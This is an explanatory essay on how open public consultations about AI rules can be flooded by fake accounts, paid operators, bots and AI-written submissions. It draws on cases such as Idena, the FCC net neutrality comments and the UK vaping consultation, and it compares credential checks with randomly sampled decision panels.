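Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, describe a broader class of digital credentials that don't require biometrics. For example, a government could offer one to everyone with a tax number. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to trace how that person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

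In a consultation, the participant's phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof would show that the participant holds a valid credential that they have not yet used in this consultation. The convener would see a pseudonym that works only on its own site. If the same person tried to register again, the system would recognise the repeat without knowing their name.

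A second identity is harder to get when issuers check people carefully and the convener accepts fewer issuers. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can decide who may take part online. But somebody with credentials from three issuers could then vote three times. The losing side of a 600 to 400 vote could reverse the result if 101 of its members each used two extra credentials. A convener can prevent this by accepting only one issuer, but this excludes people who don't trust that issuer or can't meet its requirements. A passport-based credential, for instance, excludes everyone without a passport.

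Anonymity also makes it harder to check whether participants resemble the public. A personhood credential alone doesn't show age or region, so the convener can't use it to fill quotas or weight the answers. Participants could add a separate credential showing where they live, but each extra detail makes them easier to identify.

### Real people who give up control

Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, verified its members by testing them all at the same time every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles by choosing the order of pictures that told a sensible story. Software could not do this reliably at the time, and few people could complete two tests at once. Idena therefore met one of Douceur's conditions, that everyone must be tested simultaneously.

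It also discouraged people from selling their accounts. Members earned cryptocurrency, and the system locked a fifth of it in the account. Withdrawing this money cancelled the account's verified status, so a seller could take the money after a sale and leave the buyer with an unverified account.

Instead, operators paid people to return for each test, kept the secret keys to their accounts and collected the rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40 per cent of Idena accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 per cent. If the 23 had voted together, they would have exceeded the one-third limit for supermajority rules. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman owned some of its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

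Rewards of only $2 to $14 per person for about half an hour's work attracted these operators. If an attacker paid similar amounts, renting 1,001 verified people for one vote would cost about $2,000 to $14,000. A live selfie would not prevent this, because the account's real owner could take it and then let someone else vote.

Verified people can also let an AI answer for them, as happened in some studies on Prolific. Some companies now want to connect credentials to AI agents openly. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks include a way to verify agents. Adler and colleagues think such a link could show that an agent is acting for a real person. That would be useful when an agent is buying something, but in a consultation the agent may express opinions that its owner has never considered.

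Identity checks don't stop brigading either. Adler and colleagues suggest that personhood credentials could reduce the influence of communities that try to ruin public votes. They mention an online poll to name a new flavour of Mountain Dew, where participants pushed an offensive slogan towards the top. Credentials would have helped only to the extent that the same people were voting repeatedly, because they don't prevent thousands of pranksters from voting once each.

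### Would people speak less freely?

A participant may hesitate to criticise their government or employer if the convener knows their name. Being identified can be dangerous for people under authoritarian rule. Supporters of personhood credentials reply that the convener needs to know only that each participant is a different person, and that a mathematical proof can show this without revealing names.

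Adler and colleagues accept that people may censor themselves because they fear identification, even if the credential reveals nothing, but they don't measure how common this would be. Few participants could check the cryptography themselves, and how they might gain confidence in it is one of the paper's open questions. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics, and other people might then dismiss those critics as bots.

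Participants can be identified by more than their credential. A website may recognise a visitor's browser, and people reveal a lot about themselves in what they write. Anthropic's participants each cast enough votes to make many voting records unique, so someone who knew how a participant had voted on a few unusual statements might be able to find the rest of that person's votes.

A convener could reduce the harm by requiring proof of personhood only for votes and letting anyone submit a statement anonymously. People could then raise a dangerous subject without registering, and extra accounts would add no votes. A moderator would still have to deal with floods of statements, and people afraid to register would still have no vote.

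No democratic input experiment for AI appears to have used proof of personhood. In 2024, Adler and colleagues mentioned public input on AI only as a possible future use for it. Idena is therefore useful but indirect evidence, since its operators wanted the regular payments. A consultation that paid nothing would not attract them, but a company or campaign could still spend a few thousand dollars to change the result.

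## When is open participation worth the risk of flooding?

Open participation is worth the risk when a convener wants to collect ideas, but it is a poor way to count how many people support them. One person with unusual knowledge can improve a chatbot's rules even if many worthless submissions arrive too. A percentage from an open vote means little if a campaign can supply most of the voters, even when every voter is a real person. A convener can keep most of the benefit by letting anyone submit ideas and having a random sample of people make the decision.

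### What a sample misses

A random sample of 1,000 adults will contain about five people from a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population. If three of them want chatbots to describe photographs in more detail, the convener learns almost nothing about the rest of the group, because the margin of error for five people is more than 40 percentage points. A random sample is even less likely to include people with rare knowledge. If one adult in 10,000 has worked on a suicide helpline, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. A country of 50 million adults would have 5,000 of them, and an open call needs to reach only a few.

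Moats and Ganguly criticise OpenAI's grant programme for assuming that a small group must represent the whole public. A sample is statistically representative if it resembles the population. But a group that technology companies have long ignored may need political representation, which means having participants who can speak for it. Moats and Ganguly credit Inclusive.AI with providing this because it sought out such groups.

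The researchers also ran their own small exercise with teachers in Kolkata, who asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected the teachers to object to Western examples, such as a sentence about a fox, but the teachers didn't mind the fox. One worried that if ChatGPT wrote similar questions for schools across the country, students would learn to predict them. If the researchers had drafted a ballot, they would probably have asked about Western examples instead of this problem.

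This is a good argument for asking the people affected, but not necessarily for doing so through a public link. Moats and Ganguly found the teachers through personal contacts, and they suggest that communities could choose representatives. Somebody has to decide which communities to include and who speaks for them. An open call avoids that decision, but it reaches only people who hear about it.

Online comment also suits people who can't attend an event at a fixed time. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the urban planner Kelly Hickler mentions carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. Some people in these groups could not have joined Taiwan's assembly, which was held on a Saturday afternoon, even if the lottery had picked them.

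Finally, an open process can show how strongly people feel. In a sample, someone whose job depends on a rule counts the same as someone who has only just thought about it. An EU consultation on changing the clocks drew 4.6 million responses in 2018. The Critic, a British magazine, argues that people respond in large numbers, without any conspiracy, when a policy affects their daily lives. But a response shows strong feeling only if it takes some effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that AI could reduce that effort to zero, leaving politicians unsure what matters to the public.

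### Eighteen million false comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation, the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

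| Who submitted the fake comments | Number | View of net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hired by Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | Against |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Over 7.7 million | For |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | For |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the industry group hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketing. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead they made up comments and signed them with real people's names. One company took its names from a data breach. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct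 knowledge of the fraud.

The student used software to submit comments under invented names. A phone check would probably have stopped him, because 7.7 million US numbers would cost about $2 million at the more recent average price of 26 cents. It might not have stopped the industry campaign. If anyone could have supplied that many numbers, the campaign's costs would have risen by only about half. Checking names against a register would not have caught the lead generators, since the names belonged to real people. Writing to a few hundred of those people would have exposed the fraud quickly.

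Fake comments in favour of net neutrality outnumbered those against by about 0.8 million, so by luck the two floods nearly cancelled out. This balance did not help the FCC learn what the remaining four million or so commenters thought, because their comments were mixed in with the fake ones.

Internal documents showed that the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Comments could provide that cover even though comments to a US agency are not votes. A flood can therefore be most useful when the convener has already decided and needs to appear to have public support.

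### Automated and AI-written submissions

Flooding was easier to identify in a British government consultation in October 2023 on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. Of 118,756 responses, the health department classified 90,835 as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news site's account of the same study, reports that 81.3 per cent of respondents opposed the restrictions when the bots were included, but 79.6 per cent were in favour when they were excluded.

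The bots were crude. Nearly all answered the same three questions, and many sent identical responses at high speed from a few internet addresses. The department excluded these responses from its analysis (Bowthorpe, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, 2026), and the restrictions became law. But the department refused to release the technical data behind its classification, so outsiders cannot check the corrected figure. Nobody knows who sent the responses. Headlines attributed them to AI bots, but they consisted entirely of multiple-choice answers, which a simple script can produce.

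In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, was considering fees on new gas heaters. Its proposals usually attract a handful of comments, but this one received more than 20,000 opposing emails, sent through an advocacy company called CiviClick. The authorities could not work out what had happened. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, cites agency insiders who thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. However, almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

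CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people. If so, about 4 per cent of them responded, which is plausible for an ordinary campaign. He also denied using AI in this case, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* But one email thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several messages sent from one CiviClick address carried different people's names.

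Staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had sent the emails. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. With so few replies, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. A hundred replies would have narrowed this to roughly 10 points either way, but at the same response rate staff would have had to contact about 3,400 people. Even then, the estimate could have been off if people who never sent anything were more or less likely to reply than those who did.

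The evidence of AI-written material is firmer in Australia, though the scale is smaller. Downie reported in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (2026) that a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation found AI-generated fake content in some of its submissions. The inquiry drew on 247 written submissions, few enough for staff to read each one closely.

AI-assisted messages can also overwhelm a convener when every sender is real. In Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's reporting, a Labour Party official who handles correspondence estimates that AI helped write half the emails the party receives. Researchers call swamping public bodies with AI-assisted requests "agentic flooding". Reading 20,000 emails at two minutes each would take one official about four months of full-time work.

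Banning AI-written submissions would remove some of this work, but it would also shut out people whom open participation is meant to help. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of Cabaldon's bill, notes that AI may be especially valuable to people with disabilities who want to comment. The bill specifies that an AI system is not a "person" entitled to take part in public proceedings. The committee proposed amendments to protect people who use AI to express their own views and to make it unlawful to pretend that a person has commented. Opponents said the bill would create barriers without doing much about fraud. The bill became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

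### When is organised participation an attack?

The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, considers it "extremely valuable" when many people from one camp turn up. A convener may know less about that camp's views than it thinks, or may not know how they compare with other people's. The newcomers may also never have had a chance to respond to the other side's opinions.

The objection to open participation is that people lose their equal influence when turnout depends on organisation. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have opposite interests in a rule. One has an association that persuades 20 per cent of the group to vote, while the other has no association and only 1 per cent vote. The first group casts 2,000 votes and the second casts 100, so the average member of the first group has 20 times as much influence, even though none of its voters cheated.

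Each view is right about a different use of the answers. The 2,000 extra voters help a convener understand what their group wants and why, but they make the overall percentage a worse estimate of what everyone wants. A convener can therefore welcome a campaign's arguments without treating its turnout as a measure of public support.

It is reasonable to call a campaign an attack if it deceives people about who is speaking or whether they mean what they say, but not just because it is well organised. By this test, the net neutrality campaigns were attacks because they invented people or used real people's names without permission.

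Shared wording alone does not make submissions deceptive. When Australia's medicines regulator consulted on vaping, 26 per cent of submissions from individual e-cigarette users contained text from an industry campaign's template, as Davey reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (2023). Many of these users may have agreed with every word. The industry's hidden role was the deceptive part, because companies had to declare their interests but customers sending the template did not.

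Suppose a disability group mobilises its members to comment. If 400 blind people join a consultation on image descriptions that already has 1,000 participants, they can explain problems that five people in a sample might never have met. They would also make up 29 per cent of the votes, which would seriously distort the result if the convener presented it as national opinion. Even as a guide to blind people's opinion, the result would favour those who belong to the group. The convener should publish their arguments and report their votes separately.

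**A company pays its staff to comment.** Panels also pay participants, but the fee doesn't depend on their answers. An employee who thinks the boss is watching may vote for the company's position without believing in it. The convener then learns only what the company wants, which the company could have explained in one letter, and a company with 10,000 staff gets ten times as many votes as one with 1,000. If the company hides its role, this is an attack. Staff may still know things that nobody else does, so a convener should let them contribute and ask them to declare the connection. In the British vaping consultation, 307 respondents disclosed links with the tobacco industry, according to a minister's answer published on the website Parallel Parliament.

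**A fan community joins as a joke.** Suppose 5,000 fans of a television series vote for a rule that a chatbot must always talk like their favourite character. Most don't want the rule, so counting their votes would mislead the convener just as counting the employees' votes would, even though the fans are real people and nobody has paid them. The Polis maintainers' advice still partly applies. Fans who use chatbots for role-play have a real interest in rules about fictional characters, and a convener who deleted everything they wrote might miss it. Asking each person for a reason would separate some of the jokes from the serious proposals, though people could also use a chatbot to write their reasons.

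### Letting anyone propose and a sample decide

Because sincerity is so hard to check, it's safer to use a design in which sending many participants doesn't help. The convener lets anyone submit ideas, then gives the ideas to a panel recruited by lottery, which discusses them and votes. The three groups above could all submit ideas for the panel to consider, but none could send its members to vote.

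Austria tried a version of this in 2022, when it held a national climate assembly, the Klimarat, over six weekends. Gelauff reports that more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that ran alongside the assembly and supplied input to it. Holding several conversations lets the public respond as an assembly's work develops, which a single call for ideas at the start does not.

Among the AI experiments, Recursive Public came closest. Moats and Ganguly report that members of vTaiwan told a workshop they use online statements only as a starting point for negotiations in person. Carl Miller, who worked on the project, wanted the process to move repeatedly between general principles and particular cases. But the project did not recruit a random sample to make the final choice, so the skew from its invitations remained.

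An attacker can bury good ideas without persuading anyone, by submitting more proposals than a panel can properly rate. Suppose 200 panel members each rate 50 ideas, giving 10,000 ratings. With 500 submissions, each gets 20 ratings, enough to pick out the promising ones. If an attacker adds 9,500 more, each gets only one rating. Merging duplicates, as Anthropic did, helps little if the attacker uses a language model to write 9,500 different proposals. Accepting only one idea per US phone number would make this flood cost about $2,500, and a moderator could remove the obvious nonsense.

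A randomly selected panel gives small groups few votes. A panel of 100 has a 61 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population. The group's written submissions may persuade the panel, but a convener should also invite some of its members to speak and answer questions. An organised group can still gain seats through the lottery if its members accept invitations much more often than other people.

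### Reporting open and sampled votes separately

A convener can also put the same questions to a random sample and to anyone who wants to answer, and publish the two results separately. Suppose 45 per cent of a sample of 1,000 support a rule, while 85 per cent of the 20,000 people who answer through a public link support it. Pooling the answers would put support at 83 per cent, and the sample would barely affect the result. If the results are reported separately, the sample's figure stays at 45 per cent no matter how many people use the link.

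The 40-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated. People who depend on the rule may have been more likely to use the link. The convener can test this by asking everyone in the sample how much the rule affects them. If 50 of the 1,000 say it affects them every day, and about 85 per cent of them support it, the open result probably reflects what such people want. If only 45 per cent of them support it, a campaign or false accounts become more likely explanations. With 50 people the margin of error can reach 14 points, so this test can detect only large differences.

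Reporting the open and sample results separately does not prevent misuse. A company that likes the open result can announce that 20,000 people took part and mention the sample in a footnote. Committing in advance to base the decision on the sample would make this harder.

| Design | False accounts | Organised real people | Flood of submissions | Convener's control of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
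| Open ideas and open vote | Can decide the vote | Can decide the vote | Can hide good ideas | Remains |
| Open ideas, then a sampled panel decides | Can submit ideas but not vote | Can submit ideas and may gain some seats | Can hide good ideas | Remains, especially if the convener picks the shortlist |
| Open and sampled votes reported separately | Affect only the open result | Affect mainly the open result | Can hide good ideas if anyone may add them | Remains, and the convener can choose which result to stress |

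### Who decides what people can discuss

The convener still has power over the agenda in all of these designs. Gelauff points out that a Polis convener also decides who hears about a conversation, how to advertise it and when to send reminders. An invitation sent to a company's enthusiastic users would skew an open vote even if there were no fake accounts.

Even the form of the question restricts what people can say. One grant team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred principles stating what an AI should or shouldn't do. Participants therefore proposed solutions when they might have wanted to describe problems. Moats and Ganguly argue that people should also be free to conclude that their community doesn't need AI at all. A panel that can only choose between rules for a chatbot can't reach that conclusion, however fairly the convener selects its members.

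The convener may also ignore the answer. Moats and Ganguly cite Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation Popvox, who argues that a non-binding process is not democratic and amounts to "market research". But making an open vote binding would give campaigns a much stronger reason to flood it. A company willing to bind itself would do better to commit to the decision of a sampled panel.

Outsiders can at least check how the convener handles submissions. The convener could publish everything it rejected, apart from illegal or private material, and let the panel restore any idea it wants to discuss. If there is too much to read, the panel can check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the rejected ideas were wrongly rejected, a random sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them.
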